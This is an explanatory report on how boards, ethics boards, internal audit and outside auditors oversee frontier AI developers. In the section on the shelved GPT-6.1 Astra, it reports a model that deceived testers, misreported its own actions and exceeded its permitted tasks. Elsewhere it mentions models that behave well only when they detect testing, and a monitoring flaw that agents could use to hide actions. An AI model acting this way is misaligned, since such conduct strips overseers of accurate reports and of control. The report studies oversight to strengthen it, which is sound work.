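OpenAI's arrangement dates from a reorganisation in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had reviewed the plan. These commitments allow the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release even if it is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security matters, the commercial arm's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

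On paper, this gives outsiders more protection than Anthropic's trust does, because a committee can stop a model without first replacing anyone. But at the time of the reorganisation, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the commercial board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026 should help. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he attends the commercial board only as a non-voting observer. He can hear what the commercial directors hear without sharing their responsibility for profits. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of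 losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He is only one member of the committee, but a director who says that publicly on joining is unlikely to approve everything managers propose.

The two structures have different weak points:

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | Four of seven | All the commercial arm's directors |
| Power over a single release | Only through its directors | Its safety committee can halt it |
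| Financial interest in the company | None | A large shareholding |
| Main doubt | Vacant board seat and unpublished trust agreement | Overlap with the commercial board |

The Foundation held a stake of about 26% at the reorganisation. At the $1 trillion valuation in the earlier example, that stake would be worth $260 billion, and a delay that lowered the price by 1% would cost the Foundation $2.6 billion. Its directors could reasonably consider the charitable work that money would fund, even though they wouldn't receive any of it themselves.

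### A separate ethics board

A developer can also set up an ethics board, a group separate from its directors that reviews or advises on difficult decisions. Schuett and colleagues break the design into five choices: the ethics board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and what resources it has.

An ethics board's responsibilities could range from advising directors on research priorities to reviewing each release. It could also receive reports from whistleblowers. For example, if an engineer found a severe flaw and their boss threatened to fire anyone who mentioned it, the engineer could go to the ethics board, which could then tell the directors' risk committee.

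A board's legal structure largely determines its power. An internal ethics board, made up of employees, can get information easily, but managers can disband it. An external one can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company about what stays on Facebook and Instagram, works roughly this way. When Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023, it had a budget of $20 million a year, and Meta paid several years in advance through a trust, which made it harder for the company to threaten to cut the board's funding. The worst legal consequence of ignoring a binding decision is liability for breach of contract, so a developer that expected to earn $15 billion by releasing a model ahead of a rival might ignore the decision and pay damages.

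Members need enough time and some protection. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the company shouldn't be able to remove members because of what they decide. They also think voting rules deserve more attention. If it takes eight votes out of ten to stop a release, three members can let it through. An ethics board that can meet only when the company asks is no use in an emergency.

Members of an advisory board can embarrass a company by leaving, but they can't overrule it. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven members resigned in 2022 because the company had announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Google closed its outside council on AI in 2019, a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members.

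Schuett and colleagues treat an ethics board as an extra layer of defence that mostly duplicates other bodies' work. It could do harm if the teams that test models became less careful because they expected it to catch their mistakes. A developer without a working risk committee should probably set one up before creating an ethics board, because directors already have the legal authority to stop a release.

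### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission for. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's original report, adds that it sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing demanding tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold, the day before its annual developer conference.

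Public accounts say that OpenAI, as a company, decided to hold off on releasing the model. The person they quote is Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In the quoted remarks, Jain doesn't give the test scores, say where the bar was or identify who made the final decision. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone he designated would have made that decision, but OpenAI had since announced a rewrite of the framework, so this is a guess.

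It matters who decided to halt the launch, because the same outcome could have come about in very different ways. If the Foundation's committee insisted on stopping a launch that managers wanted, that would be strong evidence that it has real power. If managers proposed the halt and the committee agreed, the directors were at least informed. If the directors learned of it afterwards, the case is no evidence of good oversight by the board, however sensible the decision was. OpenAI could settle the question in a few sentences, without helping an attacker, by giving the date of the decision, the person who made it, the bodies that reviewed it and whether anyone objected.

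Christiano says the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify that OpenAI didn't release the model, but not yet what it does next. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that OpenAI will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and that the public has to take its word that it will fix the problems. The safety committee should ask to see results from the same tests on the next version before anyone sets a launch date.

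Jackson gives OpenAI credit for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that no private company should be making it, because each has a strong financial reason to release the best model on the market and rivals may be less careful. Better boards would address only part of this problem, because a committee at OpenAI can stop OpenAI's model but has no authority over a competitor that sees a chance to catch up.

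### Whether part-time directors can do the job

Sceptics doubt that directors have the time, knowledge or independence for any of this. Schuett and colleagues note that most directors work part-time and rely on managers for information. A board that met six times a year for four hours and spent a tenth of its time on catastrophic risk would give the subject 2.4 hours a year, or 18 minutes per model if the company released eight. A committee that met every month for three hours would have four and a half hours per model, which is enough to question the risk officer and read the main test results.

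A lack of knowledge is harder to fix by scheduling more meetings. The committee can recruit an expert or two, and it should have its own budget to hire more, so that it can check the chief executive's claims without asking the chief executive for money. A single expert can also become a problem if the other directors defer to that person instead of thinking about the subject themselves.

Managers can mislead even a knowledgeable committee without lying. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can keep information from an ethics board, delay it or hide it in a long document, and these tactics would work just as well on directors. The researchers recommend comparing several sources. Managers' reports may be too optimistic and whistleblowers' too pessimistic, while internal auditors and outside reviewers are likely to be the most objective. At the hypothetical developer, the committee could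 compare the product team's summary with the risk officer's and ask the auditor to explain any difference.

Directors who often oppose the chief executive may not be renominated. Letting a trust or a foundation choose directors reduces that danger, and so would applying to directors the rule that nobody loses a seat over the substance of a decision. But independence alone may not be enough. In the bank studies, board independence was mostly unrelated to how well a bank came through the financial crisis.

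The charter should also specify what happens if the committee can't agree before the five-day hold runs out. If the model is then released automatically, managers who want the release have a reason to submit long papers late. Extending the hold instead would give them every reason to submit clear papers early.

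## Setting up an internal audit function

At the hypothetical developer, the chief risk officer reports that the coding model's filter fails in 0.4% of attack campaigns. The board committee has to decide whether to believe the figure. The testers may have stopped each campaign after ten attempts, or tested an older version of the filter. Part-time directors can't easily check this, and the people who produced the figure are badly placed to find fault with it. Companies in other industries have internal audit check such figures.

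*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) distinguishes the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large a risk is, from the head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, who tells the board how far it can trust that report. At the time of writing, Schuett had found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function.

In this section, "internal audit" means only the third line of the three lines model, which reports to the board and evaluates governance, risk management and controls. People outside corporate governance often use the term for any check a company makes on itself, so a developer that says it audits its models internally may only mean that one group of engineers tests another group's work. An outsider can find out by asking who appoints the auditors and who receives their reports.

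### What internal audit adds to safety work and model tests

Each group at the hypothetical developer answers a different question about the filter:

| Who | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model testers | How often do attackers beat the filter? | In 0.4% of campaigns |
| Safety team | How can the company lower that rate? | Retrain the filter on the attacks that worked |
| Chief risk officer | Is the risk within the tolerance? | No, the rate is four times the permitted one |
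| Internal audit | Can the board rely on these answers? | Only partly, because the testers gave up too early |

Test results can mislead the board even if nobody lies. Schuett points out that a company may never have tested for some dangerous ability, and that laboratory results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in the real world. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. A model might also behave well only because it can detect that it is being tested. Auditors can examine how the company chose its tests, ask what other developers test for, and sit in on the meetings where researchers interpret the results.

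Internal auditors can also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Schuett worries that staff will comply only superficially because a pause is so expensive. An auditor is more likely to discover this from interviews and meetings than from finished paperwork.

Schuett suggests that, like an ethics board, internal audit could also receive reports from whistleblowers, although this isn't a usual role for internal audit. Telling a journalist could spread dangerous information. Reporting to internal auditors would keep that information inside the company, and the whistleblower's manager doesn't control them.

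An independent source of information might also help a board that distrusts its chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett cautions that nobody can tell whether internal audit would have changed anything in that case.

The studies he cites from ordinary companies link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. Like the research on banks' risk officers, they mostly measure benefits to the company. Nobody has yet shown that internal audit makes a frontier developer safer for the public.

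### What to audit

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) work through four practical choices: what to audit, who audits it, how often, and what the auditors can see. They wrote partly for companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for board-level assurance.

The auditors can work at three levels:

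| Level | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests find dangerous abilities and filters block harmful answers | Fast | High |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions with the right information | Slowly | Low |

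Model-level audits address the danger most directly, but attackers keep finding new methods, so a good result may mean little six months later. These audits also can't show whether a thief could copy the model's weights. A system-level audit can show whether staff would notice and contain an attack, but not how often attacks get past the filter.

Governance audits are the cheapest kind because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, so a company may be tempted to do no others. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach. An auditor who read only the policies might well have been satisfied, but Equifax had failed to fix a known flaw in its software, which hackers then used.

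Auditors choose among hundreds of possible audits by tracing the steps that could lead to a harm, listing the controls at each step, and spending their time where the most risk remains. A sample plan from Gomez and colleagues gives 100 days to the tests for hacking ability, 100 to the filters and 80 to incident response. Those 280 days are more than a year's work for one person, so a developer with a single auditor would have to choose among these audits. It would probably learn more by following one danger through all three levels than by auditing every committee.

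### Who does the work

An in-house team knows the company and can follow a problem for years. It also works within the company's security, so confidential information doesn't have to leave the company. But the public may not trust employees to criticise their employer, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI.

An outside firm can start quickly and has auditing experience, but it has to learn how the developer works and needs access to sensitive information. If it also sells advice to the developer, it has a reason not to upset its client. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced function in 2018, later split the work between its own staff and outsiders, and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

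Gomez and colleagues think an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists gives a developer the most flexibility. The executive can keep the most sensitive material inside the company and hire, say, a hacking expert for six weeks. This seems right for a company starting from nothing, because making one good appointment is easier than making ten. The main drawback is that someone has to decide in advance who owns each finding.

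### How often to audit

Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, which is slow for a frontier developer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could appear between one audit and the next. Threats change quickly too. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people used its model but still directed the operations. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

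More frequent audits take up more of the safety staff's time, because they have to answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest different schedules for different areas. A company's decision-making usually needs only an annual audit, while an area that has just had a serious incident may need one every quarter. When something unexpected happens, auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Software can continuously check some controls, such as who has access to the weights, but the software also has to be audited.

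The audit plan also needs updating during the year, which costs much less than doing more audits. Gomez and colleagues recommend that a frontier developer at least update the plan periodically, for example every quarter.

Even the quick review takes far longer than the five days the hypothetical risk officer can hold a release, so auditors can't settle a dispute about the filter once it has begun. They have to check the testing method beforehand so that the directors already know how reliable the 0.4% figure is.

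### What auditors can see

Auditors need four kinds of information, in rising order of sensitivity:

| Kind | Examples | What auditors can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Who is supposed to decide |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedure |
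| Technical | Logs, raw test results, model weights | Whether the software works as staff describe |

An auditor can do a fair amount without access to the most sensitive material. For example, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain one of its models to be dangerous, and recommended improvements without seeing the weights. But written procedures can be misleading. At Boeing, audits connected with the 737 MAX found that staff had systematically failed to follow them.

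For technical information, the company can use a clean room, a locked-down computer environment from which the auditor can't copy anything. It can also limit how long the auditor has access and how many queries it makes. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, study the hidden reasoning of two models for signs of scheming.

If the company still refuses access, the auditors have to tell the board that they can give only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion based on less evidence than the usual "reasonable assurance". Directors should treat that limitation as important information, because a report that found no problems in the logs means little if the company withheld half of them from the auditors.

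### The rules on independence

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) set out how to keep auditors independent of the managers they examine. They took effect in January 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer (2024), and they apply to outside firms as well as employees. The chief audit executive first writes a charter, which states the function's authority and scope, and the board approves it. For a developer, the most useful rules are these:

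- The board approves the audit plan and the budget, and authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive.
- The board and the chief audit executive meet without managers present, at least once a year and preferably every quarter.
- Auditors don't assess activities for which they were previously responsible, and the IIA presumes bias if they had that responsibility within the past 12 months.
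- The chief audit executive confirms to the board every year that the function is independent, and reports any interference.

Interference can be less obvious than an order to change a report. The IIA also counts late answers to requests for information, restricted access to staff and records, and budget cuts that leave the auditors unable to do their job.

The IIA's rules are weaker on pay. The IIA recommends that the chief audit executive report to the chief executive for everyday administration, and it gives the board only "input" on the auditor's pay and performance review. At a frontier developer, the chief executive may be the person who overruled the risk officer, and few auditors would find it easy to report that about someone who has a say in their pay. The board committee could solve this by setting the pay itself. The IIA does warn against basing pay on the opinions of the managers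 under audit, or on the number of findings, which would reward auditors for reporting trivial problems.

Making internal auditors independent doesn't raise a company's standards, because they compare what the company does with its own criteria, including its risk tolerance. They could report that the board never approved the risk limit, or that managers left half the attackers out of their risk assessment, but they have no authority to set a stricter limit.

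### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer's policy requires that, before every release, the risk owner and the chief risk officer each approve the exact version that will go to users. The board committee wants to know whether this happens.

The auditors first agree on what counts as a release. They include updates as well as new models, though managers might prefer to include only new models, because even a small update to a filter can make a model more dangerous. The charter gives the auditors access to all records for the past year.

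The auditors start with the computer logs of what the company released and check that each release has an approval form with two signatures. If they started with the risk team's forms instead, they would miss the worst cases, because a release that nobody approved has no form. They extract the logs themselves because the IIA considers evidence more reliable when auditors obtain it directly.

The logs list 412 releases (an invented figure). The auditors compare the time of each release with the times of its approvals. They also compare digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if the file is altered, to check that the released version is the approved one. Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar check on whether the model in use is the one that passed the safety tests.

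Of the 412 releases, 396 followed the policy. Seven had no approval, six were approved only after release, and three had approvals for a different version. The engineers explain that all sixteen went through a route for urgent repairs, where the release software doesn't check for approvals.

The auditors write this up as a finding. The IIA suggests recording the requirement, what the auditors found, the cause, the effect and the priority. The company then adds what it will do about it:

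| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Two approvals before release, for the exact version |
| What the auditors found | 16 of 412 releases, or 3.9%, broke the rule |
| Cause | The emergency route skips the approval check |
| Effect | Users could receive a model or filter that nobody had reviewed |
| Priority | High |
| Action | Make the software block unapproved releases, with a duty officer to approve urgent repairs |
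| Owner and deadline | Head of the coding model, 60 days |

The head of the coding model may object that urgent repairs can't wait for two signatures. This is reasonable, since a slow repair can also be dangerous, so the action includes a duty officer. If the two sides still disagree, each can attach a statement to the report. The chief audit executive then presents the finding, including the 3.9% figure, to the board committee.

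After 60 days, the auditors check the repair themselves. They repeat the comparison for all the releases since the change and try to send out a harmless dummy file without approval. If little has improved, the chief audit executive can conclude that managers have accepted more risk than the company allows. Under the IIA's rules, the executive must then raise the matter with senior management and, if they don't resolve it, with the board. The board decides what to do, because auditors who ran the repair would later have to audit their own work.

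### Why a clean sample proves little

Auditors often check a sample to save time. If they had picked 25 of the 412 releases at random, they would have had about a 36% chance of finding none of the sixteen violations, and the board might then have heard that everything was in order.

The weakness is easy to calculate. If a share *p* of releases break the rule, the chance that 25 random releases are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>25</sup>. When *p* is 11.3%, that chance is 5%. So 25 clean samples show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 11%. Lower rates need far larger samples, and every one has to be clean:

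| Failure rate to rule out | Clean random samples needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A company might accept an 11% error rate in its travel expenses, where the mistakes are small and it can recover the money. But one unapproved release of a dangerous model could do more harm than all the developer's other mistakes together. At 412 releases a year, the developer would need more than seven years to produce a sample of 2,995, and a single violation in that sample would raise the required size to roughly 4,700.

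Auditors can avoid the problem for release approvals by checking every release, as in the example. The IIA encourages them to consider this because software makes it practical. A computer can match 412 log entries with 412 approvals in seconds, but people still have to investigate the exceptions.

A complete check shows what happened last year, but it doesn't guarantee the same result next year. Even if all 412 releases had been clean, the same arithmetic would show only that the process fails less than about 0.7% of the time. The auditors can get stronger evidence from the design of the control. If the release software blocks any release without two valid approvals, a forgetful engineer can't skip them. The auditors would read the code, try to bypass the control, and find out who can switch it off. If one engineer can switch it off without leaving a record, the control is much weaker than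 it looks.

None of these checks shows whether the approvers thought about their decisions. A risk owner who signed thirty forms in one afternoon probably didn't read all the test results. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for occasions when the safety framework stopped or changed a release, and for releases that went ahead despite unresolved concerns. If the records show 412 approvals and no refusals, the auditors should ask the approvers what would lead them to refuse approval.

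### How internal audit fails

Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. A chief executive may be able to do this without threats, by praising auditors who are "constructive" and signaling that a certain project is too important to disturb. At their private meetings with the chief audit executive, directors can ask which audits the team wanted to do but didn't. Outside auditors are another check, since their careers don't depend on the same managers.

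A lack of technical skill is harder to notice, because a weak audit and a strong one can both end with a clean report. An auditor trained in finance can find a missing signature but may not realise that the testers used weak attacks. The IIA tells auditors to accept only work they have, or can gain, the skills to do, and Schuett recommends both teaching auditors about AI and teaching AI specialists to audit. The 12-month rule slows the second route. A researcher who moves from the filter team to internal audit can't assess that filter for a year, but could review another team's biology tests.

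Managers may also resist internal audits because they slow work down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in its risk assessments. He argues that such delays can be in the company's interest. Alphabet, for example, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example gives less support for delays that address dangers mainly to the public, since these may cost the company more than they save it.

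An internal audit can fail even when its findings are correct, because managers may not act on them. A manager can agree with a finding, promise to fix the problem by June and then ask for another three months at each deadline. If the auditors produce 20 findings a year and managers resolve 12, there will be 24 unresolved findings after three years, and the important ones will be hard to pick out. The board committee should therefore receive a list of every overdue high-priority finding, with its owner and the number of extensions. It could also block further major releases in the affected area until the owner fixes the problem or the directors record their reasons for waiting in the minutes.

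## Commissioning an outside audit

Internal auditors can tell the hypothetical developer's board whether to trust the 0.4% failure rate for its filter. They are little help to a water company that wants to know how dangerous the coding model is, because they work for the developer and report to its board. An outside auditor can examine the same records and publish a conclusion. If it also audits other developers, it may notice that one developer skips a test the others run.

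The most detailed proposal for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), by AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and specialists at more than twenty other organisations. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party, with deep, secure access to non-public information, rigorously verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Some of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models and could get more work if developers adopted the proposal.

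### Why a model evaluation is not enough

Developers already bring in outsiders to evaluate models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that the evaluators typically give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. The results, like those of a developer's own tests, can be poor predictors of how a model behaves in real use.

An evaluation can also be accurate about a model and misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen, all of which could affect the hypothetical developer:

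- The evaluators test the model on sale, while staff use a more dangerous research version inside the company.
- An engineer loosens the filter a week after the test.
- The model is safe in a chat window but dangerous once someone connects it to tools and lets it work alone for hours.
- The public product is secure, but a thief can copy the model's weights from a training server and run them without the filter.

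An auditor would look at the company as a whole, including its models, software, computing hardware and governance. Hardware matters because a large block of unexplained computing time could mean an undisclosed training run. Reviewing governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a test report deserves less trust if its writer's bonus depended on the model's release.

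The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out slower changes to society, such as the loss of skills when people rely on AI. Because the four kinds include more than societal-scale harm, a board that mainly fears a catastrophe should say so in the contract. Otherwise the auditors could spend most of their time on other risks.

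### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | What they can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart and written statements from the company | Glaring problems in one system |
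| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents and staff in several departments | Sloppy work, favourable tests picked from a larger set, and policies that staff ignore |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, training data, and any process or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
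| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

An audit's AAL measures confidence in its conclusion, whether good or bad. An AAL-3 audit could establish with little doubt that a company's safeguards are terrible. A developer that advertises "an AAL-2 audit" without publishing the result has shown only that auditors spent months at the company, not what they found.

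Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier developers, those with systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders, which might mean any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment in the methods, and they called both dates uncertain. They think governments might eventually need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

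Their cost estimates are also rough. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. If a day's delay costs the developer in the earlier example $4 million, a $1 million audit costs as much as six hours of delay. The fee is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large developer, whose managers will probably worry more about staff time and what the auditors might find or leak.

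Brundage and colleagues want each report, at every level, to state the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as the model version and filter settings, and to expire when those conditions change. They also want the fastest-changing elements checked most often, as in internal audit.

### One claim at each level

If the developer announces that its "safeguards were in place before release", an auditor can't check the claim until the developer says which safeguards, on which model, and how well they worked. The board committee might agree on a more precise claim: when the coding model went on sale, every customer's request passed through a filter that had failed in no more than 0.1% of simulated attack campaigns.

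| Level | What the auditors might do | What they could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Attack the filter for three weeks and read the company's account of the release | The filter stops standard attacks, and nothing they saw contradicts the company | The company may have turned the filter on after release |
| AAL-2 | Repeat some of the original tests, match the tested version to the one on sale, read the approvals and interview staff | The filter passed its tests and was running when this model went on sale | Another model may have had no filter, or someone may have falsified the records |
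| AAL-3 | Follow every release as it happens | No model went on sale during the audit without its required filter | Someone may have tampered with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Check tamper-evident records, inspect data centres at short notice and compare the findings of separate teams | The claim is true even if the company tried to deceive them | The company may have used a trick that no one has thought of |

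Auditors could not confirm the 0.1% figure at AAL-1, because three weeks would hardly be enough time for the roughly 3,000 clean campaigns required. At AAL-2, they could examine the developer's own campaigns and repeat enough of them to judge whether its testers had tried hard.

Interviews may change an audit's conclusion more than extra tests do. For example, suppose a developer claims that every customer's requests pass through a filter. An engineer might mention that the sales team let one large customer bypass it because that customer wanted faster answers. The auditors would then report that the claim was true for every customer but one, and they would look for other exceptions.

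A developer's claim about its safeguards can be true and still leave out the most dangerous period, because its own staff may have used the model without any filter for months before it went on sale. A board concerned about this should have the auditors check when the safeguards took effect for internal use as well as for the public release.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Financial auditing shows how an auditor can lose its independence. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, which gave Andersen good reason to keep its client happy. Enron collapsed the following year in one of the largest accounting scandals in American history.

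Brundage and colleagues borrow several rules from finance. Audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose any they hold. People who move between a developer and an audit firm should wait before working on that developer's audit. Few people have the technical skills, so a recent employee could still do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

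Governance standards would also stop audit firms from depending too heavily on one client. Other fields often cap a client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which would be hard to meet in such a small industry. A firm that earned $1 million from each of five frontier developers would get 20% of its fees from each, and would need another $5 million of work elsewhere to bring each share down to 10%. Even a firm that met the limit might not be independent. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who ran the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did. A developer's board should therefore ask how the individual auditors are paid.

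To protect their secrets, developers may make this harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks about barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The rule would reduce leaks but make each evaluator more dependent on one company and less able to compare companies.

The board committee should choose the auditor, since managers would otherwise be choosing who checks their own work. It should also hire the auditor for several years at a fixed fee and require the company to explain publicly if it ends the contract early. Without these terms, a company can shop around for a lenient auditor, and the auditor can guess that a harsh report will lose it the contract.

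None of this removes the conflict of interest in a company paying its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues say that at AAL-3 someone other than the company must pay for the audit, and they wanted progress on alternative funding by the end of 2026. Developers could, for instance, pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors. Nonprofits could also fund audits with donations, but readers would then need to know whether the donors own shares in a developer.

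### Confidentiality, liability and publication

An auditor who sees a model's weights or training methods could leak something worth billions of dollars. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on secured devices, under agreements with penalties for leaks, and that the most sensitive material could go to only a few members of the team. They also want to prevent the developer from watching the auditors' tests and training its model to pass them.

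Having a company escort in interviews protects secrets but can discourage candor. An engineer who thinks a filter is unsafe, for example, may not say so in front of a colleague from the legal department. The audit contract should therefore let auditors speak to staff alone and protect staff who answer honestly.

The contract needs at least two liability clauses. One makes the auditor pay for leaks, and the other covers careless audits. A firm with $10 million a year in fees could never compensate the victims of a catastrophe, but the second clause can still make it more careful. An auditor also needs protection from a developer that sues over an honest but embarrassing report. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice.

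The publication clause largely determines what outsiders learn from the audit. The proposal calls for every report to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. The board receives the full report, and the public receives a shorter or redacted version. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditors record any objections it raises. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

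Developers also want time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. OpenAI included this in the principles for outside assessors that it published in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The request is reasonable if the contract sets a limit, such as 60 days. Without one, a company could delay a report indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

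### Reviews completed in 2026

Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist as of December 2025. The closest equivalent was AAL-1 work on a single subject, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first examples. Outsiders got deeper access in 2026, but the two completed reviews at OpenAI were still narrow.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October. OpenAI said it had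 repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but the researchers had not verified the repairs.

This is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a developer has missed. But the public learned much less than OpenAI did, because the company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose the redactions.

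METR and Redwood also investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers had six days on site, after an initial offer of two. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. An AAL-2 audit would take months, partly so that people could read more of the evidence themselves.

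### Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge first, and Sam Altman soon promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Reuters reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control" and that OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

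Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but if it offended Anthropic, Accenture could lose other business as well as the audit fee. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

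In October, Anthropic and Faculty were still settling what the evaluators could see and how they would report it. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. That right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, even if Anthropic means to use it only until both sides know each other better.

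OpenAI has gone further in naming evaluators and disclosing terms. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations:

| Evaluator | Subject | Main known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models undermine attempts to control them | OpenAI can withhold information and approves which staff the team may freely talk to |
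| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a handful of models |
| Goodfire | Models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

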